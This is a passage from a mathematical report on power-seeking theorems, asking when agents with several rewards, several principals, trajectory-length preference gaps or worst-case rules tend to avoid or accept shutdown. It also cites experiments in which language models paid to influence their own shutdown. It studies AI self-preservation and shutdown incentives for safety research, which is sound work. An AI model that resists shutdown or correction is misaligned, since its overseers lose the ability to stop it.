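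Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape under the agent. The feature vectors on the left are (1, 0, 0) for the triangle and (0, 0, 0) for the blank square. On the right they are (0, 1, 0) for the circle, (0, 0, 1) for the star and (0, 0, 0) for the blank square. Swapping features can turn the triangle's vector into the circle's or the star's, but never changes the blank square's. The right therefore contains two copies of the left, and the guarantee rises to two thirds. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, for example, the agent goes left only in the two of the six arrangements that give the triangle the 5. If all three weights are negative, a blank square is best, and since both sides have one, they tie in every arrangement.

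Turner gives a condition for when a symmetry between states carries over to their features. Swapping the states and then reading off the features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping the features. In the grid, swapping the triangle for the circle and then reading off the features gives (0, 1, 0). Reading off (1, 0, 0) at the triangle and then exchanging the first two entries gives the same vector.

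Features can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the only two features are whether the agent is dead and whether it is alive. Every way of staying alive has the same vector, (0, 1), and death has (1, 0). An agent that maximises the weighted sum dies if the weight on death is larger, which is true in one of the two ways of assigning the weights to the features. Turner notes that in the same environment, the tendency to survive might have been 1,000 to one or more if rewards were assigned to raw states instead.

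In other cases, leaving out information creates a tendency to survive where there was none. If a utility function can depend on everything an agent does and sees, histories can still differ in which buttons a player presses after dying. In a deterministic game, as many histories then begin with dying as with surviving, so optimal agents have no tendency either way. If the utility function can depend only on what the agent sees, all histories after death look the same, so more distinct histories begin with surviving. Swapping the histories that begin with dying and those that begin with surviving is no longer allowed, because it would turn a utility function that ignores actions into one that depends on them.

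### When the signs of the weights decide

Exchanging weights doesn't change how many are negative. For example, weights of −2 and −1 can become −1 and −2, but both are still negative. In some environments, the signs of the weights alone determine what the agent does.

Turner shows this with grids where the features are the agent's coordinates, so the reward is α₁x + α₂y. In one grid, going up leads only to (0, 1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and beyond. If going up is strictly best, exchanging α₁ and α₂ makes going right strictly better than going up, so the agent goes right in at least half of each orbit. In another grid, going left leads to (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). Exchanging the coordinates of (−1, 0) gives (0, −1), which isn't available on the right, so the options on the right don't contain a copy of those on the left. However the weights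 are arranged, the agent goes right if both are positive and left if both are negative.

If the designer uses only positive weights, the agent in this grid always goes right. The number of options on the right doesn't explain this. Both sides have equally many squares, so a count of outcomes would suggest no tendency either way.

Turner reasons in the same way about reinforcement learning in two video games. In the strategy game StarCraft II, he imagines rewarding an agent with a weighted sum of the resources it has at the end of a game against a fixed opponent. If any weight is positive, training should produce an agent that gathers as much of that resource as it can, so it must avoid losing early. If all the weights are negative, the agent should learn to throw its resources away, and then it has no reason to care about losing. If all are zero, the agent learns nothing and soon loses. In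 Minecraft, a game of mining and building, he imagines a reward based on a weighted sum of the iron ore and coal stored in chests near the starting point after two in-game days. A competent learner should stay alive if either weight is positive. If both are negative, it won't fill the chests, but it has little else to learn from.

Turner didn't train any of these agents. A reader disputed his analysis of negative weights in StarCraft, arguing that a player who starts with large stocks and wants to end with none might first have to cripple an opponent who could interfere, or build factories to spend faster. Turner replied that the standard game starts with few resources, which a player can spend on a unit or two, but he agreed that other games could give different incentives. Negative weights therefore don't rule out power-seeking in general, and their effect depends on what the particular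 game requires. Turner has since written that he considers the whole analysis technically correct in its narrow claims but irrelevant to alignment in practice, because it treats reward functions as the goals of trained agents.

### The key and the sword

Turner and Tadepalli use features in discussing Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can collect keys, swords, torches and amulets. Suppose each item in the player's inventory at the end adds a fixed positive amount to the reward, with all the amounts different, and a learning algorithm can explore the first room and three more to its right. A player who stays in the first room ends with a key or nothing, while one who leaves can also end with a sword or with both items.

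If training produces a player who stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise the player would have gone for the sword. Swapping the two values then produces a player who leaves. Each set of values that makes the player stay therefore has a counterpart that makes the player leave, so at least as many sets of values lead to leaving as to staying.

The argument is needed only for imperfect learners. If every item has positive value, a key and a sword together are worth more than a key alone, so a perfect maximiser leaves. Turner and Tadepalli expect stronger explorers, such as the Go-Explore algorithm, to be easier to retarget because they discover more of the possible inventories.

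The paper proves a three-to-one tendency toward leaving for a player who can reach the whole level and picks a final screen with the highest reward. Staying can yield a single key, while leaving can yield a single sword, torch or amulet, which gives three copies of the single-item outcome. Because players can also hold combinations of items, swapping features may not map the full set of possible inventories onto itself. The proof therefore starts with only the four single-item inventories, where the key is chosen at most a third as often as the other three together. Adding the remaining inventories can only reduce the key's chances and improve those of leaving, since each one either requires the player to leave or is at least as easy to get outside as inside.

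The result is stated for all real weights, although the last line of the proof covers only positive ones. The discussion of learning algorithms also excludes a reward of zero for everything. Shuffling that reward doesn't change it, so if a learner stays in the first room when it gets no reward, no shuffle can make it leave. Even where the three-to-one guarantee holds, it is much smaller than the guarantee for rewards on individual screens.

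### Outcomes that no weights make best

In version 1 of the running example, Pac-Man's rewards are (10, 0) for death, (0, 10) for the apple and (4, 4) for the cherry. If the first reward has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, death scores 10w, the apple 10(1 − w) and the cherry 4. Either death or the apple always scores at least 5, so no non-negative weights make the cherry best, even though neither of the other two outcomes Pareto-dominates it. The agent dies if w is above one half and takes the apple if w is below it, so it survives under only half the weights even though two of the three outcomes involve survival.

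This agrees with the theorem. Exchanging the two rewards turns death's vector into the apple's and leaves the cherry's unchanged, so B contains one copy of A and the theorem guarantees a ratio of one to one. Adding more fruit can't easily improve this ratio, because an orbit has at most two members when there are two weights. If one member favours death, at most one favours survival, so the tendency can be stronger than one to one only if no weights favour death.

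The cherry loses because weighted sums are linear. If an option's value vector is an average of other options' vectors, in any proportions, its weighted sum is the same average of their weighted sums, so it can't be higher than all of them. An option can be uniquely best only if its value vector is a corner of the *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains all the value vectors.

If the weights can't be negative, the corner must also lie on the side that faces higher rewards. The three vectors in the example form a triangle, and (4, 4) is the corner nearest to zero. It would be the best of the three if both weights were −1, since it would score −8 and the others −10. Papers on agents with several objectives usually use "convex hull" to mean only the side that faces higher rewards. For instance, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines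 it as the set of policies that maximise the weighted sum for some weights.

In the single-reward theory, Turner and colleagues similarly ignore any policy that isn't uniquely optimal for some reward function and discount rate, such as one that alternates between two squares when the agent could stay on the better one. When every outcome can have its own reward, every outcome the agent can get for certain passes this test. Reducing outcomes to two numbers can push some of them off the outer edge, as happens to the cherry, so a count of outcomes can include ones that could never be the best choice.

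The mining company has the same problem if one site yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and a third yields some of both but less overall. The third site may never be the most profitable, whatever the prices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* concludes that an owner who still prefers it, perhaps to supply two kinds of client, cannot be using a weighted sum. *Common pitfalls to avoid while using multiobjective optimization in machine learning* (2024) illustrates the worst case, in which weighted sums reach only the two end points of a curve of undominated trade-offs.

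The limitation matters for AI systems because most reinforcement learning methods that turn many rewards into one use weighted sums, according to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning policies with several objectives. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use tools, proves that a training stage that tries weights from the whole range recovers the trade-offs on the hull but not the others.

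Letting the agent randomise doesn't restore the missing options. A coin toss between death and the apple has the value vector (5, 5), which beats the cherry on both rewards. With enough such mixtures, the available vectors form a convex set. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the standard theorem that, under a convexity condition, every undominated option is optimal for some non-negative weights. But the coin toss is optimal only when the weights are equal, and then it ties with both death and the apple. Mixtures add no corners to the set, so they don't change which weights strictly favour each side.

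### Why counting corners isn't enough

Counting only the corners still doesn't give the share of weights under which the agent survives. If the cherry's vector were (6, 6), all three outcomes would be corners, each of them best under some positive weights. The agent would die if w were above 0.6, so it would survive under 60% of the weights, not the two thirds that counting corners gives. With (5.1, 5.1), the share would be 51%, and with (9, 9) it would be 90%. There are three corners in each case, but the range of weights under which a corner is best depends on how far it sticks out.

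These shares also depend on the units. Measuring the second reward in units twice as large changes the apple's vector to (0, 5) and the cherry's to (4, 2). Death is now optimal whenever w is above one third. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to death in either order, so both versions in this orbit favour death. The maze is the same, and the agent could make the same choices as before with suitably rescaled weights, but exchanging the weights now means something different. The two-to-one result for joint shuffles still holds in any units, because joint shuffles never exchange one reward for another.

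The following table uses the original units again and compares the two ways of varying the agent by showing when a maximiser dies in each version of the running example.

| Versions | Death's value vector | Weights on the first reward that lead to death | Choice with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (10, 0) | Above 0.5 | Death |
| 3 and 4 | (0, 10) | Below 0.5 | A fruit |
| 5 and 6 | (4, 4) | None | A fruit |

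The last column shows the two-to-one tendency that the theorem guarantees when the weights are fixed. It supports a claim about someone who knows how an agent weighs its rewards but not which outcomes those rewards will favour. A developer who has fixed the rewards and is adjusting the weights stays within a single row. In the first two rows, half the weights lead to death, and in the third none do. The developer can't tell which case applies from the number of fruits, but needs the value vectors and the range of weights they are likely to try.

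## Agents that rule out only Pareto-dominated options

A designer who can't say how much one reward is worth in terms of another may not want to set weights. A more cautious rule rejects an option only if it is *dominated*, meaning that another option is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The remaining options are *Pareto-optimal*. There are often several, and the rule doesn't rank them, so whether the agent tends to keep its options open depends on how it picks from the Pareto-optimal ones.

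In the running example, none of the vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) dominates another, so all three outcomes are Pareto-optimal in all six joint shuffles. The table compares four ways of choosing among the undominated outcomes, both over these six shuffles and over the 36 versions in which each reward is shuffled separately. The counts are this report's own derivations, not published results.

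| Rule | Joint shuffles: survival / death / tied | Separate shuffles: survival / death / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only whether a set contains an undominated option | 0 / 0 / 6 | 14 / 4 / 18 |
| Pick an undominated option at random | 6 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 4 / 12 |
| Keep death unless something dominates it | 0 / 6 / 0 | 14 / 22 / 0 |
| Keep the apple unless something dominates it | 6 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 6 / 2 |

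(In the last two rows, an agent that gives up its default picks at random among the undominated options that dominate it.)

### Asking whether a set contains an undominated option

The 2021 theorems concern whether a set of options contains an optimal one. The closest equivalent here is whether it contains an undominated one. In the running example, both death and the fruits meet this condition in all six versions, so the theorem holds but is uninformative.

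Shuffling the rewards separately produces some versions with less conflict. For example, an outcome that gets the vector (10, 10) dominates the other two. Death alone is undominated in 4 of the 36 versions, and only fruits are undominated in 14, which exceeds the two-to-one ratio that the theorem guarantees. The other 18 versions are still ties. Adding more rewards produces more ties, because an option must at least match another on every reward to dominate it.

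An agent that may randomise can rule out more options. In versions 5 and 6, death has the vector (4, 4) and the fruits have (10, 0) and (0, 10). Tossing a coin between the fruits gives (5, 5) on average, which beats death on both rewards, so the agent rules out death. In the other four versions, death has (10, 0) or (0, 10), which no mixture of the fruits can dominate, so those versions remain ties.

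### Picking an undominated option at random

The agent could instead pick uniformly at random from the undominated options. In the running example, it would then pick each outcome with probability one third, so it would survive two thirds of the time in every version. Its choices depend only on value vectors, so the derivation for lists of rewards covers this agent for any number of rewards.

Averaged over the six versions, this agent is as likely to die as a maximiser, although the count of six versions to none makes it look safer. The maximiser dies in two of the versions, while this agent, which picks at random, has a one-in-three chance of dying in each.

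The rewards contribute very little to this tendency. If no option dominates another, the agent chooses an outcome at random. With 999 fruits and one ghost, it would die one time in a thousand.

### Keeping a default

An agent could also start from a default and leave it only for an option that dominates it. A committee works this way if each member can veto changes. If the default is death, the agent picks death in all six versions of the running example because no other option dominates it, so in this example it behaves like Turner and Tadepalli's agent that always picks death.

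The theorem doesn't apply because the rule refers to an outcome by its label, as does a tie-breaking rule that favours death. Death is still the default after its vector is swapped with the apple's.

The default matters only when rewards conflict. With a single reward and no ties, any outcome with a higher reward dominates the default, so the agent ends up with the best outcome and has the usual two-to-one tendency towards survival. Under joint shuffles, each reward vector is assigned to death equally often, so the share of versions in which the agent keeps death equals the share of vectors that are undominated. That share is one third if a single vector dominates the others, and 100% in the running example.

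### How often the default stands

Averaging over separate shuffles shows how the default's hold grows with the number of rewards. Suppose there are n options and d rewards, each reward gives the options n different values, and every way of arranging those values is equally likely. Let M(n, d) be the average number of undominated options. The default is as likely as any other option to be among them, so it stands with probability M(n, d)/n. Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978), in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors and applications*, studied this kind of average. One can calculate it from the recurrence

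M(n, d) = M(n − 1, d) + M(n, d − 1)/n.

To see why, take the option that does worst on the last reward. It can't dominate any other option, so removing it doesn't change which of the others are undominated. On average, M(n − 1, d) of the others are undominated. Since the removed option loses to all of them on the last reward, it is undominated exactly when none of them beats it on all the remaining d − 1 rewards. Its rank on the last reward is independent of its ranks on the other rewards, so this happens with probability M(n, d − 1)/n.

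The recurrence starts from M(n, 1) = 1, because only the best option is undominated when there is one reward, and M(1, d) = 1, because nothing can dominate a lone option. For three options and two rewards it gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6. For two options and three rewards it gives 1 + 3/4 = 7/4, and adding a third option gives 7/4 + 11/18 = 85/36. Dividing the three-option values by three gives the probability that the default is undominated, which is 1/3 with one reward, 11/18 with two and 85/108 with three. The figure for two rewards matches the 22 versions out of 36 in the table above.

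A direct count confirms these fractions. Each alternative beats the default on all d rewards with probability 1/2ᵈ, and both do so with probability 1/3ᵈ. The default is therefore undominated with probability 1 − 2/2ᵈ + 1/3ᵈ.

The next table applies the same method to larger cases.

| Number of rewards | Default stands against 2 alternatives | Default stands against 999 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
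| 1 | 33.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 15.7% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 76.5% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The bottom right figure can be found without the recurrence. With 20 rewards, a given alternative dominates the default with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The probability that at least one of 999 alternatives dominates it is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, which is just under 0.1%.

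Suppose that death is the default and the 999 alternatives all involve survival. With one reward, the agent survives 999 times out of 1,000, as one would expect from the power-seeking theorems. With 20 independent rewards, it dies at least 999 times out of 1,000. An agent that faces the same options and rewards but picks at random among the undominated options dies only one time in 1,000 on average. Both agents reject exactly the dominated options, so their death rates differ only because they choose differently among the undominated ones.

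### Why the default may not hold

The calculation assumes that an option's performance on one reward is unrelated to its performance on the others, which is unlikely for the rewards people give to a real system. If all 20 rewards instead rank the options in the same order, they act as a single reward, and the chance that none of the 999 alternatives dominates the default is only 0.1%. If there is an even chance of full agreement or full independence, the default is undominated about half the time.

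In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues informally that having several goals weakens the case for expecting agents to resist shutdown. Staying active may help an agent achieve one of its goals without serving its goals as a whole, because it may conflict with another goal, such as respecting what people want. Predicting resistance therefore requires specifying what the goals are, how much each matters and how the agent balances them. The default rule is an extreme case of his point, since the agent won't avoid shutdown if shutdown does better on even one reward.

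Defenders of the traditional argument for power-seeking can reply that money, computing power and time are useful for many purposes, so an agent that stays active and gathers them may do better on all its rewards at once. To see how large this benefit must be in the running example, suppose that surviving adds the same bonus to both of each fruit's rewards. With a bonus below 4, no fruit dominates death, so an agent whose default is death still accepts death in all six versions. With a bonus of at least 4, some fruit dominates death in versions 5 and 6, where death has the compromise vector. With a bonus of at least 6, some fruit dominates death in every version. For instance, a bonus of 6 turns the compromise vector (4, 4) into (10, 10), which is as good as death's (10, 0) on the first reward and better on the second.

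Whether gaining extra resources dominates the default depends on the full list of rewards. A single reward for using little electricity, or for complying promptly with a shutdown request, could prevent dominance however much the other rewards improve. But a designer who relies on such a reward needs it to be accurate in the situations where it matters, because the agent leaves the default as soon as no reward counts against leaving.

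The table of probabilities also compares the default only with single alternatives. An agent that can randomise might find a mixture of alternatives that beats the default on every reward, even if no single alternative does. Such an agent would rule out the default more often than the table shows. How much more often depends on the size of the rewards as well as on how they rank the options.

The result depends on which option is the default. An agent whose default is the apple survives in all six versions of the running example, and in 28 of the 36 separate shuffles it is more likely to survive than to die. With 20 independent rewards, an agent whose default is to continue its current task stays active as reliably as an agent whose default is shutdown accepts shutdown. The rule makes agents less likely to depart from their default, so it makes them easier to switch off only if shutdown doesn't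 count as a departure.

### Principals who disagree about the facts

So far, an option's values under different rewards have all come from the same probabilities. That no longer holds when an agent acts for several people who disagree about how the world works. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study such agents, for example a robot that a family shares or an AI system that two countries own jointly. They call the people or groups that the agent serves its *principals*. Each principal has a utility function and a set of beliefs, and uses its own beliefs to judge every policy. A policy is Pareto-optimal if, whenever one principal expects a different policy to be better, another principal expects it to be worse. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree.

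In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake evenly gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet on the colour to an even split.

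No fixed weighting of their utilities leads to this result. An agent that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, gives it all to Alice if her weight is higher, and gives it all to Bob if her weight is lower. The colour makes no difference except at the boundaries, where the agent is indifferent between two of these choices and could use the colour to decide. Critch and Russell show that even then, at least one principal expects no more than 20.

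The paper's main theorem describes what a Pareto-optimal agent does instead. Each principal starts with a weight. As observations arrive, the agent multiplies that weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to them. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum, using each principal's own beliefs to work out that principal's expected utility. (The theorem allows a starting weight of zero, although a policy that ignores one principal can be dominated by another that does equally well for the rest. The claim that every such policy is Pareto-optimal needs positive weights.)

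If the weights start equal, a red cake shifts them to nine to one in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20. The bet also beats splitting the cake for any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11. If the weights start equal and Alice's beliefs do this well on three separate observations, the ratio reaches 729 to one, and the agent serves her almost exclusively.

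The proof turns the problem into one with a single utility function. In this combined problem, a weighted coin decides at the start whether the agent is in the world as Alice describes it, with her utilities, or in the world as Bob describes it, with his. An optimal policy maximises the weighted sum of the utilities that the two principals each expect. The agent never sees the coin, but as it observes more, it updates its estimate of which way the coin fell, and this update is the shift in weights.

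The shift can decide whether Pac-Man lives. Take version 1 of the running example, where death is worth (10, 0), the apple (0, 10) and the cherry (4, 4), and suppose each reward belongs to a different principal. The first is 90% sure that the maze has red walls, and the second is 90% sure that they are green. The colour doesn't affect the routes or the rewards. With equal starting weights, death scores 9, the cherry 4 and the apple 1 if the walls are red, so the agent dies. If they are green, the scores of death and the apple swap, so the agent survives.

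Principals who share the same beliefs always assign the same probability to the observations, so their relative weights never change. Critch and Russell recover Harsanyi's weighted sum as this special case, and the earlier result for fixed weights applies to it. When beliefs differ, each policy produces a separate lottery for each principal, and a swap of outcomes has to match all of these lotteries at once.

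The following derivation shows how easily that can fail. Suppose both principals agree about the maze, except that the second thinks the apple is poisoned with probability one half, so heading for it may end in death. Both expect going left to end in certain death. Swapping death and the apple would turn going left into a policy that both principals expect to end safely at the apple, but no such policy exists. Swapping death and the cherry does turn going left into heading for the cherry. But it also turns the second principal's view of the apple route into a gamble between the cherry and the apple, which that principal doesn't think any route offers. Neither swap qualifies, so the two-to-one guarantee no longer holds.

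The original proof works again if we relabel the beliefs along with the rewards and routes, because each policy then has the same value vector as its counterpart had before. When death and the apple are swapped, for example, the second principal considers the apple safe but thinks going left leads to the apple half the time. However, the orbit now includes principals who doubt that the ghost is deadly, and a claim about most versions is only as relevant as those beliefs are plausible.

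### Preference gaps based on trajectory length

An agent that picks at random among undominated options has gaps in its preferences. It picks at random between (10, 0) and (4, 4), and also between (10, 0) and (5, 5), even though it prefers (5, 5) to (4, 4). The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using such gaps to make agents easier to shut down. Under his proposal, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent has preferences only between trajectories (courses of events) in which it is shut down after the same length of time. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), lacking a preference means choosing at random. In an environment without chance, the agent picks a length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length.

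Suppose dying gives Pac-Man a short trajectory and the two fruits give him equally long ones. If he picks each length with probability one half, he dies half the time under all six versions of a utility function, and adding more fruit of the same length makes no difference. The theorem doesn't apply because length is a fixed feature of each outcome. Under the utilities (0, 5, 10) for death, the apple and the cherry, he picks death with probability one half. If we swap the utilities of death and the apple, he never picks the apple, because the cherry is just as long and has higher utility. For the theorem to apply, the swap would have to give the apple the probability that death had before. Only swaps between outcomes of the same length do this reliably, so tendencies can persist within each length. For example, a POST agent may still tend to gather resources if most trajectories of a given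 length involve doing so.

Cullen and colleagues write that the theorems predicting incentives to prevent or cause shutdown all assume complete preferences, meaning preferences without such gaps. The derivation for lists of rewards doesn't need that assumption, since it covers the agent that picks at random among undominated options. But it doesn't cover POST agents, because the gaps in their preferences depend on trajectory length.

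When outcomes depend on chance, most actions leave several trajectory lengths (times until shutdown) possible. Thornley proves that Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) and some further conditions lead an agent to compare actions by adding up their expected utilities for each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. The agent then acts as if it couldn't affect when it will be shut down, so it has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

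To train agents this way, Cullen and colleagues reduce the reward for choosing the same episode length repeatedly and keep the agent from remembering its earlier choices. They tested the method on small grids where agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. They measured neutrality, which is how evenly agents spread their choices over the lengths, with an even split between two lengths scoring 1. On 200 grids kept out of training, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77. A language model given written versions of the task scored 0.96. Cullen and colleagues also let language models pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

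Neutrality makes an agent less useful when more time would be valuable. Thorstad describes a grid where pressing the button adds three steps to a two-step game and brings more coins within reach. A conventional agent learns to press it, while a fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand times as many coins. The measure of usefulness in these experiments misses this loss because it compares the agent's coins with the most it could have collected in the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised that total would always choose the longer game here and so violate POST.

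## Agents that choose by the worst case

An agent that only rejects dominated options still needs a way to choose among the rest. It can use *maximin* (MaxMin in the earlier examples), which picks the option whose worst value is highest. An option can have several values because the agent has several rewards, or because it has one reward but doesn't know how its environment will respond. The tendency to keep options open remains almost unchanged when there are several rewards, but it can reverse when there are several possible environments, so that most shuffles of the reward lead the agent to accept shutdown.

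### The worst of several rewards

In the running example, a maximin agent picks the compromise vector (4, 4). It dies only in versions 5 and 6 and survives in the other four, which is the two-to-one ratio that the result for joint shuffles guarantees.

The agent's history can change which vector it prefers. Skalse and Abate point out that a maximin agent that can gain a unit of either reward may need to check how much of each it already has. Suppose Pac-Man has already collected 6 units of the second reward. The three vectors become (10, 6), (0, 16) and (4, 10), and the first now has the highest minimum. He therefore dies in versions 1 and 2 instead of 5 and 6. The ratio stays the same because past rewards add the same amount to every outcome, however the outcomes are labeled.

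### Letting the agent toss a coin

Maximin agents often do better by randomising. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a minimal example with two actions. The first yields 1 under one reward function and 0 under another, and the second does the reverse. Either action alone guarantees only 0, but choosing each half the time guarantees an average of one half under both reward functions.

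In the running example, an even mix of (10, 0) and (0, 10) has the value vector (5, 5), which beats (4, 4). In versions 1 to 4, death has one of the two extreme vectors, so the agent accepts a 50% chance of dying. In versions 5 and 6, fruits have both extreme vectors, so the agent always survives.

These ties depend on the units. If we measure the second reward in units half as large, its numbers double and the vectors become (10, 0), (0, 20) and (4, 8). The best mix now puts probability two thirds on (10, 0) and one third on (0, 20), which gives an expected 6⅔ on each reward. The table shows the chance of death for each agent.

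| Maximin agent | Versions 1 and 2 | Versions 3 and 4 | Versions 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must pick one outcome | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Must pick one outcome, already has 6 of the second reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| May randomise | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| May randomise, second reward in smaller units | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The derivation for lists of rewards extends to agents that randomise if it is applied to the agent's chance of ending up in each set, rather than to the lottery it picks. This change is needed because a coin toss between death and a fruit belongs to neither the smaller set nor the larger one. Swapping the vectors of death and the apple also swaps the agent's chances of ending up at each, provided that it doesn't use labels to break ties between equally good mixtures. The lemma's premises then hold for these chances, and the two-to-one tendency follows. In the third row of the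 table, no version favours death, two favour survival and four are tied.

A maximin agent that may randomise never settles on the compromise outcome, (4, 4), although one that must pick a single outcome always does. The lowest of several values equals their lowest weighted average, since the least favourable weighting puts all its weight on the lowest value. Grand-Clément uses this to prove that if the agent may randomise, its best guarantee equals the highest weighted sum available under the least favourable weights. Here those weights are equal, and they give 5 to each extreme vector but 4 to the compromise, so the compromise falls short of the best guarantee. No other non-negative weights make it the best outcome either.

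The 50% chance of death assumes that the agent sticks to the result of the toss. Suppose the coin lands on death in version 1. Going ahead now has a worst value of 0, while the cherry has a worst value of 4, so an agent that applies maximin again won't go ahead. It will toss again if it can, and otherwise it will take the cherry and survive.

### Policies that no single reward makes uniquely best

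An agent can also mix rewards over time. Suppose one state pays (1, 0) at every step, another pays (0, 1), and the agent can stay in either or move between them. Staying put gives an average of 0 on one of the rewards. Alternating gives one half on both. Among deterministic policies that always take the same action in the same state, alternating is the only one that maximises the worst average. (With discounted rewards and a start in the first state, this holds for discount rates above about 0.62. Below that, the agent does better to move to the other state and stay there.)

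Turner and colleagues ignore these policies because no single reward makes them uniquely best, and several of their results rely on leaving them out. They show in Propositions 6.6 and 6.12 that one state tends to have more POWER than another if its policies include a copy of the other's policies that *can* be uniquely best. The remaining policies don't need a match. Theorem 6.13, on where average-reward maximisers end up, requires matching whole sets, but Turner and colleagues still ignore the same policies when checking that a swap won't disturb the agent's other long-run behaviours. Leaving them out is safe with a single reward, because some policy that can be uniquely best always attains the maximum.

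The shortcut fails for maximin. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and each side has two states. On the left, it can settle in either state or alternate between them. On the right, it can settle in either state but can't alternate. Each side has two policies that can be uniquely best for a single reward, so the shortcut would treat the sides as equal. The vectors (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) and (2, 2) can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, four for each row of the table.

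| Vectors on the left | Best worst value on the left | Best worst value on the right | Agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 5, by alternating | 4 | Left |
| (4, 4) and (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | Left |
| (10, 0) and (4, 4) | 4 | 2 | Left |
| (0, 10) and (4, 4) | 4 | 2 | Left |
| (10, 0) and (2, 2) | 2 | 4 | Right |
| (0, 10) and (2, 2) | 2 | 4 | Right |

The agent goes left in 16 of the 24 versions. Without alternation, it would go right in the top row, and the versions would split evenly, 12 to each side. Predicting what a maximin agent does therefore requires matching every policy on one side with a policy on the other, including policies that no single reward makes uniquely best. Proposition 6.9, on keeping options open at every discount rate, already does this. Propositions 6.6 and 6.12 remain true as statements about POWER, which is defined by single rewards, but they don't predict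 maximin choices.

For shutdown, the correction favours survival. An agent in a terminal state can't alternate with anything, so every alternating policy requires it to stay on. The usual n-to-1 tendency holds for an agent that can only settle in one state. Adding alternating policies can only raise the chance that it stays on, so the tendency still holds. If Pac-Man could spend half his time at each fruit, he would get (5, 5) in versions 5 and 6 and prefer this to death's (4, 4), so he would survive in all six versions. A coin toss at the start is different because death can be one of its results.

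### The worst of several environments

An agent with a single reward function may still not know how likely each outcome of its actions is. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set of possible transition functions instead of one, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across that set. The agent has no probabilities for which transition function is the real one, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity.

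Designers who focus on safety have adopted the worst-case rule. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that judge each policy by what it guarantees under the least favourable hypothesis they haven't ruled out. The argument is that averaging over hypotheses can mislead an agent whose model of the world is wrong, or whose environment responds to its policy.

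Grand-Clément shows that if the agent is unsure only which of several rewards is the right one, its problem is mathematically the same as maximin over a list of rewards. Uncertainty about transitions changes the problem more, because each option then corresponds to a set of lotteries, one for each possible environment.

Suppose an agent can shut down or take one of two survival options. Shutdown leads to a known outcome. Each survival option leads to one of two outcomes, and the agent doesn't know which. All five outcomes are different. If shutdown is worth 6, one survival option is worth 10 or 2, and the other is worth 8 or 4, then the worst cases are 6, 2 and 4. The agent therefore shuts down, although either survival option might have turned out better.

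A count over all 120 shuffles of five distinct values shows how common this is. (The count is a derivation, not a published result.) Shutdown wins if it is worth more than the worse outcome of each survival option. This requires at least one outcome from each pair to be worth less than shutdown. Shutdown takes each of the five ranks in 24 shuffles:

- If shutdown ranks highest or second highest, it always wins, which accounts for 48 shuffles.
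- If it ranks third, two of the other outcomes are worth less. They come from different pairs in four of the six possible cases, which gives 16 more.
- If it ranks fourth or fifth, at least one pair lies entirely above it, so it never wins.

The agent therefore shuts down in 64 of the 120 shuffles, or 8/15. If it knew where each survival option led, it would compare shutdown with two known outcomes and choose shutdown in a third of the shuffles.

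Relabelling can't turn one possible outcome into two, so the larger set contains no copy of the smaller one and the power-seeking theorem doesn't apply. As in the earlier maze without copies, a different rule can reverse the tendency. An agent that judged each option by its best possible outcome would shut down only when shutdown was worth more than all four alternatives, which happens in 24 of the 120 shuffles.

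### More options against more uncertainty

The same reasoning covers any number of survival options. Suppose there are n of them, each with m possible outcomes, and that all the outcomes have different values. A random shuffle ranks the outcomes in the same way as independent draws from a uniform distribution. Let t be the chance that a draw beats shutdown's value. A survival option beats shutdown only if all m of its outcomes do, which has probability tᵐ. Shutdown therefore beats every survival option with probability (1 − tᵐ)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of t gives the share of shuffles in which the agent shuts down:

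∫₀¹ (1 − tᵐ)ⁿ dt = m/(m + 1) × 2m/(2m + 1) × … × nm/(nm + 1).

For two options with two outcomes each, this is 2/3 × 4/5 = 8/15. When m = 1, it is 1/(n + 1), the share for a known environment.

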